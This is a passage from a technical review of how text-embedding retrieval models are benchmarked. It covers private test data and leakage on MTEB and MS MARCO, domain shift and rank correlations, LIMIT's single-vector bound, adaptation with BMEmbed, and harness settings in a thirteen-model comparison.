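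The scores fit Octen's description, but Voyage AI wasn't the only company whose models ranked higher on the private half. Its two models rose from fourth and seventh place on the open half to first and third on the private half, while Google's model rose from sixth to fourth and Cohere's from ninth to fifth. The gap for Google's model, 8.57 points, also lies between those for the two Voyage models. A small advantage from access is still possible, but the scores give no particular reason to suspect one.

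MTEB later removed the "Private" column from the RTEB tables and changed the code so that only open datasets count towards a model's rank. The removal is temporary, according to a code comment that cites issue 3902. In late November 2026, MTEB's *RTEB Multilingual* page still had the removal notice and an invitation for developers to request private tests.

Based on the January averages, this change would move Qwen3-Embedding-8B above Google's model and voyage-3.5, and MoD-Embedding above voyage-3-large. Octen's 8B model ranks first with or without the change. Access to the private data no longer gives anyone an advantage in the current ranking, but developers can now download and tune their models on all the datasets that count toward it.

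### Testing through an API

Even with impartial maintainers, a private test can leak to the owner of a proprietary model. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a paper on AI safety audits, points out that testing through an API sends the questions to the owner in plain text. Contracts and promises not to log the data reduce the risk, but the evaluator still has to trust the owner, and the data can accidentally be included in later training.

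Testing retrieval through an API exposes the whole corpus as well as the queries, because the API has to embed both. The evaluator keeps the labels, but that may not help much. The leading models score around 80 on RTEB's private half, so a model's owner could guess many of the right answers by running the model on the logged queries and documents. Maintainers can avoid this exposure with open-weight models by running them on their own computers.

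The leak can affect only the scores of the model's successors, not the score of the model under test. One response is to count only a company's first result on each private dataset and replace the data before testing its next model. *Double Blind Evals* proposes a system in which the evaluator writes the test against a mock version of the model's interface and neither side has to reveal its material to the other. A similar project in medicine has tested encrypted imaging models inside a protected cloud environment. No embedding benchmark has adopted such a system so far.

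### Leaks through repeated scoring

Scores also leak information about a hidden test set. MS MARCO's passage and document leaderboards publish the test queries but withhold the labels, so a team can find out its score only by submitting its rankings. Lin, Campos and colleagues, who organised these leaderboards, warn in *Fostering Coopetition While Plugging Leaks* (2022) that every submission still leaks some information about the test set.

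At TREC, every team submits a few rankings by a deadline, before anyone sees a result. On a leaderboard, a team can instead submit a ranking, look at the score, keep the changes that seem to help and try again. After enough rounds, it has tuned its system to the hidden labels. Several teams can do this together without meaning to. If the leading team publishes its code, others can make small changes and submit the results, and some of those will score higher by luck.

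Reporting the best of several submissions inflates the score more when the test set is small. Suppose a team submits 24 equally good versions over a year and reports the best score. If the difference in score between two versions has a standard deviation of 0.25 per query, the reported score will be about 0.4 points too high on the passage leaderboard, which has 6,837 test queries. It will be about 5 points too high on a dataset with 50 queries, the minimum that RTEB allows.

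Other leaderboards have had far more submissions. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites the ARC Prize, a reasoning contest. By 2024, its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and they acknowledged a risk of overfitting even though no contestant had seen the tasks.

Lin and colleagues responded with a set of rules, most of them added after problems had appeared:

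- A team may submit at most two rankings in any 30 days, and none that differ only in small ways, such as the random seed.
- Teams have to identify themselves. Some organisations had tested the leaderboard under nondescript names and asked for their real name only after a good result. Authors whose papers are under anonymous review can still hide their names from the public for up to nine months.
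- Submitted rankings are encrypted, so that other teams can't search them for clues about which passages are relevant or merge the best ones into a new entry.

To look for overfitting, Lin and colleagues compared scores on the hidden queries with scores on the development set, whose labels are public. This is a sounder comparison than the one between RTEB's halves because both sets of queries come from the same source and have similar labels. Scores on the hidden set were mostly a little lower. The gap grew moderately over time for whole documents, which may indicate some overfitting to the development set, but the researchers found nothing alarming. Such a split still can't show whether a model is good only at MS MARCO's type of question, since both sets contain that type.

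Requests for private RTEB tests go through public issues and a few maintainers, which probably keeps repeated scoring rare. Tulkens considers this the main benefit of private data, since a company with a lot of computing power can no longer improve its score by endless trial and error on its own. But he also notes that keeping the leaderboard up to date takes substantial effort.

### Private content with public design

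Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, propose keeping a benchmark's content private and publishing its design in full. The content consists of the questions, the answers and the rules for turning results into a score. The design is a statement of what the benchmark is meant to measure, with evidence that it does.

One of their examples is the Face Recognition Vendor Test run by NIST, the institute that also runs TREC. Companies submit their algorithms to NIST, which tests all of them on the same images in the same environment. It often keeps the images secret even after a test has ended. It publishes its protocols, along with detailed reports that rank the companies and analyse errors and differences between demographic groups. NIST has no commercial stake in the result. Truong and colleagues still rate the openness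 of its design as only moderate, because outsiders can see little of the specific tasks.

RTEB already follows part of this proposal by publishing descriptions and samples of its private data. It lacks evidence that a high private score predicts good results in a company's own search system, and its organiser is not as independent of the market as NIST. Publishing a list of everyone who has had access to each dataset would be an easy improvement. Truong and colleagues also recommend replacing hidden data regularly, which would limit the damage from both API tests and repeated scoring. Lin and colleagues had considered introducing a new MS MARCO test set every quarter but had not done so by 2022. They saw no fundamental obstacle but lacked the people and resources.

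Truong and colleagues count the scoring formula as content to hide, which suits retrieval less well than the rest of their proposal. They cite economic models in which hiding the weights makes competitors spread their effort over several goals. But someone who buys an embedding model for legal search needs to see the legal scores separately, whatever the weights in the overall ranking.

The hardest part to copy from NIST would be getting companies to hand over their models. Lin and colleagues once planned to let teams submit a complete program that would run on hidden queries. Researchers liked the idea in the abstract but didn't want to do the extra work. Lin and colleagues also expected companies to be reluctant to release software that might contain proprietary models. Sellers of embedding models would probably be reluctant too, unless large customers asked for such tests before buying.

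## Do benchmark rankings hold for other subjects and kinds of query?

Domain shift is a difference between a benchmark and a model's actual use, whether in the texts, the queries or what counts as relevant. It usually lowers scores, but it matters for choosing a model mainly when it changes how the models rank. The few published correlations suggest that rankings hold well when only the texts change, but poorly when the task changes too. Across 30 embedding models, scores on MTEB's English retrieval tasks had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with scores on a benchmark for the long-term memory of AI assistants.

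### Embedding models and BM25 since 2021

Of the four embedding models that Thakur and colleagues tested on BEIR in 2021, TAS-B came closest to BM25, averaging 2.8% below it, and DPR was the weakest, averaging 47.7% below. A good score on the dataset used for training was a poor guide to how models ranked on other datasets. TAS-B beat ANCE by 2 points on MS MARCO, which both were trained on, but trailed it by 17.3 points on TREC-COVID.

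Some of BM25's lead came from missing labels. Thakur and colleagues labelled 980 unjudged pairs of queries and documents from TREC-COVID, without knowing which system had retrieved which document. BM25's score rose from 0.656 to 0.668, while that of ANCE, an embedding model, rose from 0.654 to 0.735, turning a tie into a clear lead for ANCE. TAS-B's score rose to 0.555, still far below BM25's. They checked only this dataset, so the effect on the overall average is unknown.

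Newer models usually beat BM25 on unfamiliar text. Killingback and Zamani tested six embedding models on their 2025 benchmark, CRUMB, which has eight tasks with long or multi-part queries. All six beat BM25's average nDCG@10 of 0.128, and the best, GTE-Qwen2-7B, reached 0.346. But BM25 beat five of the six on queries that combine categories, such as "German spy comedy films, or 2000s comedy-drama mystery films".

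### Five kinds of domain shift

A company's documents and queries can differ from a benchmark's in at least five ways:

- Vocabulary: Wei, Han and Yang (2025), in *Adapting General-Purpose Embedding Models to Private Datasets Using Keyword-based Retrieval*, imagine a pharmaceutical company whose staff search for an internal product code, PHX-121. A model that has never seen the code may not connect it with the right documents.
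- Form of query: MS MARCO's queries average six words. One CRUMB task uses descriptions of half-remembered films, which average 726 characters and often leave out the title and the actors' names.
- Document length: MS MARCO's passages average 56 words and TREC-COVID's documents 161. TAS-B probably did badly on TREC-COVID because it favoured short texts. The documents it retrieved had a median length of 10 words, against 160 for ANCE.
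- Language: Saad, Cretì and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Embedding Models for ESG Data*, ranked 14 models on questions about companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) record. One model, mxbai-embed-large, came sixth in English and eleventh in Italian.
- Idea of relevance: A CRUMB query asks whether eviction cases in Tennessee start in the high court. A passage that answers the question for Ohio is on the right topic but useless.

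A new collection usually differs in several of these ways at once, so a fall in score is hard to trace to any one of them.

### How well do rankings carry over?

The most direct evidence is a rank correlation between two benchmarks. *LMEB* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares 30 models on MTEB's English retrieval tasks and on a new memory benchmark. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026) compares MTEB's retrieval tasks with much smaller versions of the same tasks, and *SHELF* compares two collections of texts that models classify by subject. The figure for English and Italian below is calculated from Saad and colleagues' scores.

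| Comparison | What differs | Models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTEB retrieval and smaller versions of it | Corpus size | 18 to 24 | about 0.97 |
| Subject labelling on two collections | Texts | 24 | 0.96 |
| ESG questions in English and Italian | Language | 14 | 0.62 |
| MTEB retrieval and procedural memory | Texts, queries and relevance | 30 | 0.60 |
| MTEB retrieval and semantic memory | Texts and queries | 30 | 0.16 |
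| MTEB retrieval and dialogue memory | Texts, queries and relevance | 30 | 0.14 |
| MTEB retrieval and episodic memory | Texts, queries and relevance | 30 | 0.13 |
| MTEB retrieval and all memory tasks | Texts, queries and relevance | 30 | 0.26 |

The 0.96 may overstate how well rankings hold for search, because it comes from subject labelling. The 24 models also include some very weak ones, which are easy to place last on any collection.

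LMEB has 22 English datasets that test retrieval of four types of memory. Episodic memory covers past events, and dialogue memory covers what someone said in earlier conversations. Semantic memory covers passages from papers, reports and books. Procedural memory covers tools and past experiences that could help with a new task.

The order of the models changed a lot. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, one of the strongest general-purpose models, came 14th of 30 with an average nDCG@10 of 55.9, behind a model with 435 million parameters. Qwen3-Embedding-4B scored 53.2, the same as e5-small-v2, which has only 33 million parameters. With 30 models, the 95% interval for the overall correlation runs from about −0.1 to 0.57, so the true value could be moderate but is very unlikely to be high.

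Zhao and colleagues conclude that the two benchmarks emphasise different abilities. This explains the low correlations for dialogue and past events better than it explains the one for semantic memory, which is mostly ordinary passage search. One of the semantic memory datasets, SciFact, also appears in BEIR in another form. If unfamiliar tasks were the main cause of the low correlations, semantic memory should have had the highest of the four, but procedural memory did.

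Two other causes are plausible. The 30 models' averages span only 11 points, so small differences can move a model several places. Training on MTEB's datasets may also have inflated some models' MTEB scores. Zhao and colleagues didn't separate these causes. The second is especially worth testing because, if it is real, the MTEB order is wrong even for ordinary search.

The choice of embedding model also matters less than the gap between first and last place on the benchmark suggests, because adding a reranker can raise a model's score by more than that gap. All 13 rerankers that Zhao and colleagues tried raised the average score of KaLM-Embedding-V2.5, a mid-ranking embedding model, and the best added 13.8 points.

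Some changes in ranking come only from how a benchmark combines its results, such as by mean or by Borda count. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (2026) applied different ranking schemes to the same scores and found that the choice of scheme had a moderate effect on retrieval rankings.

### The ESG benchmark

Saad and colleagues' results appear to show that the ranking of models changes with language. The open-weight Qwen3-Embedding-4B led in English with an nDCG of 0.983, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large led in Italian with 0.975. The test is weak evidence about search, though. GPT-4.1 wrote 312 queries in each language and three documents for each query, one relevant, one partly relevant and one irrelevant, and an expert reviewed them. The models only had to rank those three documents.

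The irrelevant document nearly always came last, so almost every error was a reversal of the other two. One reversal lowers a query's nDCG from 1 to 0.913. The English scores run only from 0.952 to 0.983, but that range means the weakest model reversed the two documents for about 56% of the queries and the strongest for about 20%.

By the same calculation, Google's gemini-embedding-001, which fell from fifth place in English to thirteenth in Italian, ranked the partly relevant document above the more relevant one for about 82% of the Italian queries. Random ordering would do so for 50%, so poor Italian alone wouldn't explain the result. The model must have systematically ranked partly relevant documents higher, perhaps because they repeated more of the query's words.

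Shortening the vectors to 16 numbers also raised Qwen3-Embedding-4B's English score, from 0.983 to 0.992, but 16 numbers are probably too few to search a large corpus. This study gives a company with Italian documents good reason to test models in Italian, but not enough evidence to decide which one to buy.

### Complex queries

Models scored far lower on CRUMB than the same kinds of model do on BEIR, and four different models came first on at least one of its eight tasks. Lion-DS-8B, an embedding model trained only on MS MARCO, was the best at finding scientific papers from a description of several criteria. But it was the worst of the eight neural models tested (six embedding models and two that produce weighted keywords) at finding theorems that help with a mathematical problem. These two tasks have only about 70 queries each, so small gaps on them mean little, but Lion-DS-8B scored 0.033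 on theorems and the leader scored 0.374.

The rankings still showed some consistency across tasks. GTE-Qwen2-7B, its smaller version and Promptriever took the first three places on four tasks: legal questions, clinical trials, theorems and code. Promptriever and Lion-DS-8B are built on versions of the same language model and were both trained on MS MARCO, but Promptriever's developers added instructions to the queries, along with passages that would be relevant if not for the instruction. Promptriever averaged 0.318 on CRUMB, and Lion-DS-8B averaged 0.179. Killingback and Zamani think the instructions were an important cause of this gap, though the two models also differ in other ways.

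They don't report a correlation with MTEB, but they note that the GTE models rank near the top there for their size. This is some evidence that the same group of models does well on both benchmarks, even if the order within the group differs.

### Can embedding models tell near-copies apart?

Two texts can share a topic and almost all their words while only one of them is right. In *EXECRETRIEVAL*, Kapoor and Khan (2026) tested whether embedding models can pick out the right one when the texts are code. They used language models to produce 939 Python tasks, each with one correct function and up to four faulty copies that differ from it by a single edit, such as "less than" instead of "less than or equal to". They ran every function against a set of tests to confirm which worked. The embedding model searches all 4,694 functions using a description of the task. Its exec@*k* is the share of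 queries for which at least one of the first *k* results passes the tests.

The best model at first place, Gemini Embedding 2, had an exec@10 of 1.00 but an exec@1 of only 0.331. It always found a working function within ten results, but put one first for only a third of the queries. Kapoor and Khan also recalculated exec@1 with some or all of the faulty copies removed. The last row shows what a random choice among the versions of the right function would score:

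| | No faulty copies | One | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Embedding 2 | 0.993 | 0.678 | 0.331 |
| Gemini Embedding 001 | 0.984 | 0.718 | 0.329 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.976 | 0.613 | 0.214 |
| Mistral Embed | 0.928 | 0.615 | 0.224 |
| Random choice | 1.000 | 0.500 | about 0.200 |

The scores fell sharply, but the order of these four models barely changed. Qwen3 and Mistral swapped places, but they had been only 0.01 apart with all the copies present. Both were hardly better than chance at telling working code from faulty code, and Gemini was only somewhat better.

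The cut-off affected the ranking more. The two Gemini models were level at exec@1, but the older Gemini Embedding 001 led by 6.6 points at exec@3, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The older model would be the better choice for a coding assistant that runs several candidates against tests.

BM25 had an exec@10 of 0.422 here, much lower than even the weakest embedding model's 0.671. It is unknown how often real code collections contain both a correct function and a faulty near-copy of it. Kapoor and Khan think this is plausible where an assistant stores its failed attempts or an index covers old versions of a program.

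*Coverage Under Contradiction* (Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced CoverageBench-Negate, a set of about 63,000 document pairs. Each pair contains an ordinary document and a version in which a language model reversed a single claim. For example, a sentence about a child's white blood cell count returning to normal became one about the count often remaining elevated. Three retrievers scored both versions. When the edit changed less than 2% of the document, BM25 scored the original higher in 84% of pairs, Qwen3-Embedding-8B in 58% and jina-embeddings-v5-text-small in 56%.

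BM25 reacted more to the edits than the two embedding models did, which Abrishamchian and colleagues describe as distinguishing the versions better. But a preference for the original isn't a correct answer, because the queries are the original topics, which don't indicate which version is true, and the benchmark credits both versions as evidence for a claim. An even split may be what a neutral system should produce. The result shows that the two embedding models barely respond to a reversed claim, which is a problem for anyone whose documents include superseded rules or corrected reports.

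They also added the edited documents and reversed claims to the original benchmark and measured how many of the claims the first 20 results covered. On a version of nDCG that gives less credit for repeated information, BM25 lost 8 points on average and the embedding models lost 14 to 15. The embedding models started with higher scores and, judging by the relative losses, probably stayed ahead. Three systems are too few to establish whether negation changes the order of embedding models.

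### What can a single vector represent?

Some failures might come from the use of one vector per text, however much training data a model has. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, make this argument with a proof and a small test called LIMIT. (Orion Weller also led the re-annotation of DL19.)

Suppose that a corpus has $n$ documents and that, for every possible set of $k$ documents, some query should return exactly that set. Each set then needs a query vector that scores all its documents above all the others, by a gap of at least $2\gamma$. Any two of these query vectors must be at least $2\gamma$ apart, or they couldn't rank their documents differently by enough. All the vectors have length 1, so only a limited number of them can be that far apart in a space with $d$ dimensions, where $d$ is the number of values in each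 vector. Comparing volumes gives

$$\binom{n}{k}\le\left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{d},\qquad\text{so}\qquad d\ge\frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}.$$

For a million documents and $\gamma=0.1$, the vectors need at least 12 dimensions to return every possible pair, 52 for every set of ten and 3,296 for every set of a thousand. Most current models have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, so this bound is a problem only for very long lists of results.

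In practice, embeddings need more dimensions than the bound. Weller and colleagues adjusted query and document vectors directly, with no text involved, until each query returned the right pair of documents or the method failed. A hundred documents needed more than 18 dimensions, where the bound gives 4. They estimate that 1,024 dimensions would be enough for every pair among 4 million documents, and 4,096 for every pair among 250 million, but these estimates extrapolate from much smaller cases.

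The LIMIT test turns this into text. Each document lists things one person likes, and each query asks who likes a certain thing, such as Hawaiian pizza. Each of the 1,000 queries has two correct answers, and together the queries cover nearly every pair among 46 people. The full version adds almost 50,000 other people.

Leading embedding models struggled to reach a Recall@100 of 20% on the full version. With only the 46 relevant documents, the best embedding model's Recall@2 was still below 60%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model, answered all 1,000 queries correctly when given all 46 documents at once. BM25 was nearly perfect on the full version, but its success depended on exact wording. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the 46 documents with synonyms, BM25's score fell by more than 89% and Qwen3 Embedding's by 39%.

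The models do fail this test, but the proof doesn't explain why. Adjusting the vectors directly solved the 46-document version with 12 dimensions, but models with more than a thousand dimensions failed it. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that this points to other weaknesses in the models. Unfamiliar text isn't the main cause either, since training on similar examples raised one model's Recall@10 only from near zero to 2.8%.

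Later papers look for the cause elsewhere. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy* (2026) separates what vectors can represent from what a model can learn to produce, and tests both on LIMIT and BEIR. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026) notes that bounds like LIMIT's vanish as vectors gain dimensions, and describes a limit that doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) refines the theory, but its experiments also adjust vectors directly instead of using real models and datasets.

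Another objection is that real users would ask for only a tiny and far from random fraction of the roughly 1.25 billion document pairs in the full LIMIT corpus. Weller and colleagues reply that queries with "and", "or" and "not" can pick out almost any set of documents, and that search agents increasingly write such queries. The best score on CRUMB's task with queries like these was only 0.231, which fits their concern, although that task is also difficult for other reasons.

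LIMIT is most relevant to documents that list many unrelated facts, such as CVs or product specifications, where a query may concern any one of those facts. A company with such documents has good reason to test BM25 or late-interaction models alongside ordinary embedding models. GTE-ModernColBERT, a late-interaction model, did far better on LIMIT than ordinary embedding models, though it didn't solve the test.

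### Should benchmarks also test how well a model adapts?

The benchmarks described so far test models as released, but a company can also train an open-weight model further on its own documents. This can raise or lower the model's scores. In 2021, Thakur and colleagues trained TAS-B separately for each BEIR dataset on synthetic queries. Its score rose from 0.481 to 0.619 on TREC-COVID but fell from 0.463 to 0.358 on Natural Questions.

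Wei and colleagues propose BMEmbed, a method that needs no human labels. A language model writes queries about events in the company's documents. BM25 ranks the passages for each query, and the method samples one passage from each of several bands of the ranking. The method then trains the embedding model to reproduce BM25's relative scores for those passages. These scores are a rough guide to which rare words matter in the collection.

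The evaluation used two models, GTE-Qwen2-1.5B and the larger e5-mistral-7b, and public datasets that appeared after both. The table gives mean average precision over the first ten results, multiplied by 100, with GTE first and e5-mistral second. A language model chose the positive examples for the contrastive training.

| | Financial news | Financial reports | Legal documents |
|---|---|---|---|
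| BM25 alone | 25.9 | 37.5 | 1.6 |
| As released | 22.2 / 20.3 | 32.8 / 28.1 | 6.3 / 6.5 |
| After contrastive training | 21.5 / 16.7 | 35.2 / 35.1 | 5.5 / 5.4 |
| After BMEmbed | 26.5 / 27.6 | 36.2 / 38.4 | 7.5 / 7.1 |
| As released, merged with BM25 | 25.8 / 27.0 | 41.0 / 39.6 | 6.5 / 7.2 |
| After BMEmbed, merged with BM25 | 28.3 / 28.4 | 41.6 / 41.9 | 7.2 / 7.1 |

BMEmbed improved both models and reversed their order on all three datasets. On financial reports, GTE led by 4.7 points as released and trailed by 2.2 after BMEmbed. On legal documents, the gaps were less than half a point, so the reversal could easily be noise. The adapted GTE still trails BM25 on financial reports, although Wei and colleagues write that the adapted models consistently beat it.

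This is a good reason to test adapted models, at least for a company that intends to adapt one. But how well a model adapts also depends on the training method. GTE was ahead on all three datasets after contrastive training, though very narrowly on two, while e5-mistral was ahead on two after BMEmbed. A leaderboard column for adaptability would therefore have to fix the training method, the synthetic queries and the computing budget, and its ranking might not hold for a company that used another method.

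Merging the unadapted model's results with BM25's needs no training, and it matched or beat BMEmbed in three of the six cases. With both methods together, the two models were never more than 0.3 points apart, although e5-mistral had started 4.7 points behind on financial reports and has more than four times as many parameters. A company using both methods could therefore have picked the smaller model with almost no loss in performance.

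## Can open and proprietary models be tested under the same conditions?

Open and proprietary models can be tested under mostly the same conditions. An evaluator can send the same queries and passages to a company's API and to a downloaded model, use exact search on both sets of vectors, and score the results with the same labels. In August 2026, Sanchez and Dehnad published such a test of thirteen models. But the owner of a proprietary model can change it without notice and often doesn't disclose its training data, and evaluators can't remove either difference. The "same conditions" are also hard to define, because models expect different inputs. Rewording the query instruction changed the score of one of the thirteen models by 11.6 points.

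### Gaps in the public results

MTEB ranks both open and proprietary models. *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues, 2026) lists the multilingual leaderboard's averages for 25 models, three of them proprietary. Google's gemini-embedding-001 averages 68.37, a little below the open-weight Qwen3-Embedding-8B (70.58) and llama-embed-nemotron-8b (69.46). OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large averages 58.96.

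Myntti and colleagues wanted scores on WebFAQ, a multilingual set of questions and answers, but in February 2026 MTEB's results repository had none for the three proprietary models. They judged it infeasible to run the test themselves because WebFAQ has more than 100,000 examples per language. They also left out four open-weight models, including Qwen3-Embedding-8B, for lack of computing power.

At $0.13 per million tokens, the price Sanchez and Dehnad give for text-embedding-3-large, a million examples of 100 tokens each would cost $13, so the API fee for one such dataset is probably not the main obstacle. But a full benchmark multiplies that bill by dozens of datasets and several models, and companies limit how fast customers can send text. Volunteers run much of MTEB and have asked companies for help. In early 2025, a leaderboard visitor called people-search-assistant complained in *Why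 is MTEB unusable after UI upgrade?* that filtering for Voyage AI's models produced an empty row. A maintainer replied that the scores were missing and that he had asked Voyage for API credits to run the multilingual benchmark. A company that declines such a request can keep its model out of a comparison without refusing to be tested.

Some benchmarks leave out proprietary models. *HAKARI-Bench* compares 55 retrieval methods under unified conditions on 551 small tasks. None of the methods is a paid commercial model, and nearly all have about a billion parameters or fewer. The benchmark shortens and compresses vectors in the same way for every embedding model that supports these steps. Both steps happen after the model returns its vectors, so they would work just as well on vectors from an API. Its developer, Yuichi Tateno, lists commercial APIs as future work.

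### Why MTEB could not reproduce reported scores

MTEB's leaderboard used to collect scores that developers had published on their own model pages. The maintainers later replaced these with a central repository of results, which anyone can submit and others can review. Each model now needs a reference implementation, meaning code that runs it as intended. When the maintainers reran models for this change, they often failed to get the reported scores. Chung and colleagues trace the failures to differences in how models have to be run:

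| What differs | Example |
|---|---|
| Fixed prefixes | E5 models expect "query:" before a query and "passage:" before a document |
| Instructions for each type of task | Nomic's models use different ones for different tasks |
| Which texts get an instruction | NV-Embed adds one to queries only |
| Length of the vectors | One Nomic model doesn't rescale its vectors to length 1 |
| Extra parameters | jina-v3 loads different additional weights depending on the task |
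| Extra stages | CDE encodes text in more than one stage |

The BGE models scored far below their reported results because MTEB's software didn't add their prefixes. The maintainers could reproduce the reported scores once they built in support for prefixes. Earlier comparisons of the BGE models with others would have reflected a fault in the harness, the code and settings that run and score a model.

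Mistakes of this kind are easy to miss because the software still returns vectors and a plausible score. Proprietary models have the same problem. Users of Cohere's API set input_type, and users of Google's set task_type, to declare whether a text is a query or a document, and the company processes the two differently. Someone who embeds queries as documents gets worse results without any warning.

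The benchmark's own code can change too. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that minor releases of MTEB sometimes included incompatible changes. They now record the software, dataset and model versions with each result so that others can reproduce it.

### Other settings that change a score

Rescaling matters when the harness compares vectors by their dot product. Suppose the query's vector is (1, 0), document A's is (0.8, 0.6) and document B's is (1.2, 1.6). A has the higher cosine similarity, 0.8 against 0.6, but B has the higher dot product, 1.2 against 0.8. *HAKARI-Bench* computes both and keeps whichever gives the better score on each task. This treats all models alike, but it makes their scores slightly too high because the choice depends on test labels, which a real user wouldn't have.

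The text that goes into the corpus is also a setting. Sanchez and Dehnad embedded each passage with its title, and then repeated the test for ten models without titles. Leaving out the titles clearly lowered nine of the ten scores, by 1.46 to 4.73 points. The tenth model, text-embedding-3-large, lost 0.79, which could be noise. As a result, two pairs of models changed places:

| Recall@5 | With titles | Without titles |
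|---|---|---|
| Cohere Embed v4 | 60.21 | 57.92 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 59.48 | 58.69 |
| NVIDIA nv-embedqa-e5-v5 | 57.69 | 52.96 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 55.38 | 53.48 |

An early version of their own test had this fault. They had included titles when indexing the passages for the other models but not for NV-Embed-v2. The mistake lowered NV-Embed-v2's score by about 2.5 points and made a newer NVIDIA model look better than it, when the two were level. They found it only when they reran the models to calculate intervals.

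Gemini Embedding 2 can return vectors of 128 to 3,072 numbers, so its score means little without the length used. An evaluator can compare models at full length or at equal storage. *HAKARI-Bench* does both. One of its settings keeps 256 numbers and stores only the sign of each, which takes 32 bytes per vector, compared with 4,096 for 1,024 numbers at 32 bits each. It then rescores the first 100 search results with the original vectors. According to *HAKARI-Bench*, how well a model withstands such compression depends on its training and can't be predicted from its size. A ranking at full length may therefore not hold when vectors are compressed to save memory.

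Models also have different input limits. Many open-weight models cut off text after 512 tokens, while text-embedding-3-large accepts 8,191. This makes no difference on passages of 80 words, the average in Sanchez and Dehnad's corpus, but it could decide the result on long contracts. For such texts, an evaluator must choose whether to give every model the same short passages or let each one use its full limit.

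### Thirteen models on one harness

Sanchez and Dehnad took their 1,000 multi-step questions and 11,656 Wikipedia passages from a dataset called MuSiQue, and tested every model without a reranker or an approximate index. The intervals are bootstrap intervals:

| Model | Maker | Availability | Recall@5 | 95% interval | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Embed-8B | NVIDIA | Open-weight | 69.79 | 68.13–71.43 | 77.54 |
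| NV-Embed-v2 | NVIDIA | Open-weight, non-commercial | 69.55 | 67.89–71.20 | 78.12 |
| gemini-embedding-001 | Google | API only | 67.24 | 65.45–69.01 | 76.35 |
| Nemotron-3-Embed-1B | NVIDIA | Open-weight | 64.32 | 62.63–65.98 | 72.79 |
| Llama-Nemotron-Embed-1B-v2 | NVIDIA | Open-weight | 63.73 | 62.03–65.42 | 71.35 |
| Embed v4 | Cohere | API only | 60.21 | 58.45–61.98 | 69.08 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B | Alibaba | Open-weight | 59.88 | 58.16–61.60 | 68.53 |
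| text-embedding-3-large | OpenAI | API only | 59.48 | 57.68–61.29 | 70.15 |
| nv-embedqa-e5-v5 | NVIDIA | Licensed service only | 57.69 | 55.98–59.40 | 66.27 |
| mxbai-embed-large-v1 | Mixedbread | Open-weight | 55.71 | 53.85–57.56 | 64.35 |
| text-embedding-3-small | OpenAI | API only | 55.38 | 53.62–57.12 | 64.78 |
| BGE-M3 | BAAI | Open-weight | 54.93 | 53.23–56.62 | 62.89 |
| voyage-3.5 | Voyage AI | API only | 54.08 | 52.24–55.93 | 63.68 |

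An open-weight model ranks first, the best proprietary model ranks third, and models of both kinds rank near the bottom, so neither group is consistently better.

The two leading models scored about the same. Nemotron-3-Embed-8B is 0.24 points ahead at Recall@5 (95% interval −0.94 to 1.43) and slightly behind at Recall@10. It did better on 112 questions, worse on 109, and the same on the other 779. The test could reliably detect only differences of about 1.7 points or more. Showing that the two models are within half a point of each other would take about 12,500 questions, even if they were exactly equal. The other eleven models are all clearly below Nemotron at Recall@5, even after correcting for the number of comparisons.

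Sanchez and Dehnad didn't give every model the same number of attempts. For the open-weight models, they generally tried several query formats and kept the best. NV-Embed-v2 got four attempts, scoring 66.90 without an instruction and 69.42, 69.53 and 69.55 with three different instructions. The proprietary models and Nemotron-3-Embed-8B got one each, which for the proprietary models used the provider's documented setting. Sanchez and Dehnad point out that the unequal number of attempts worked against their main finding, because Nemotron matched NV-Embed-v2's best score in its only attempt.

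That is true of the two leaders, but not of the comparison between open and proprietary models further down the ranking. Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B scored between 48.3 and 59.9 depending on the wording of its instruction. With the worst wording it would have come last, and with the best it ranks just above text-embedding-3-large. The best wording was also chosen on the same 1,000 questions used for the final score. The intervals don't account for this choice, so Qwen's 0.4-point lead over OpenAI's model means very little.

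The Qwen model may also have been at a disadvantage because its vectors were cut to 1,024 numbers and it handles images as well as text. It is a different model from Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which ranks near the top of MTEB. BGE-M3 can combine three kinds of search, but Sanchez and Dehnad tested only its ordinary vectors. Both choices are reasonable in a comparison of single-vector search, but the table doesn't show how well the best free models can do.

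Five of the thirteen models come from NVIDIA because Sanchez and Dehnad wanted to know whether NVIDIA's commercial models match its research model. The choice doesn't affect any model's score, but other makers had fewer chances to place a model near the top.

A larger limitation is that the test covers one dataset. In a small pilot on a second set of multi-step questions, 2WikiMultihopQA, the two leaders were again level. Google's model trailed NV-Embed-v2 by 0.12 points, well within the noise, compared with 2.31 on MuSiQue. The rank of Voyage's model varies more. It is last on MuSiQue but first of 29 on legal, technical-support and medical documents in *Embedding Benchmarks* by AIMultiple, a commercial analyst firm. That test uses nDCG@3, so the metric differs as well as the subject.

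Sanchez and Dehnad are building retrieval systems to sell, and they acknowledge that a winner that can be used commercially is convenient for them. They have published their code and every model's score on every question, so readers can recalculate the intervals or compare any two of the thirteen models without paying to embed the passages again.

### Licences and costs

An NVIDIA employee explained in 2025 that the company doesn't allow commercial use of NV-Embed-v2 because some of the model's training data had the same restriction. Sanchez and Dehnad think that data is MS MARCO, which appears in NV-Embed's published list of training data and whose terms limit it to non-commercial research.

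NV-Embed-v2 has nevertheless become the standard baseline for search on MuSiQue. Three leading systems, HippoRAG-2, PropRAG and SAG, got their best results with it. Sanchez and Dehnad found no mention of the restriction in the papers or the linked code. A company that copied one of these systems would have to replace the embedding model, and the published score wouldn't apply to the replacement.

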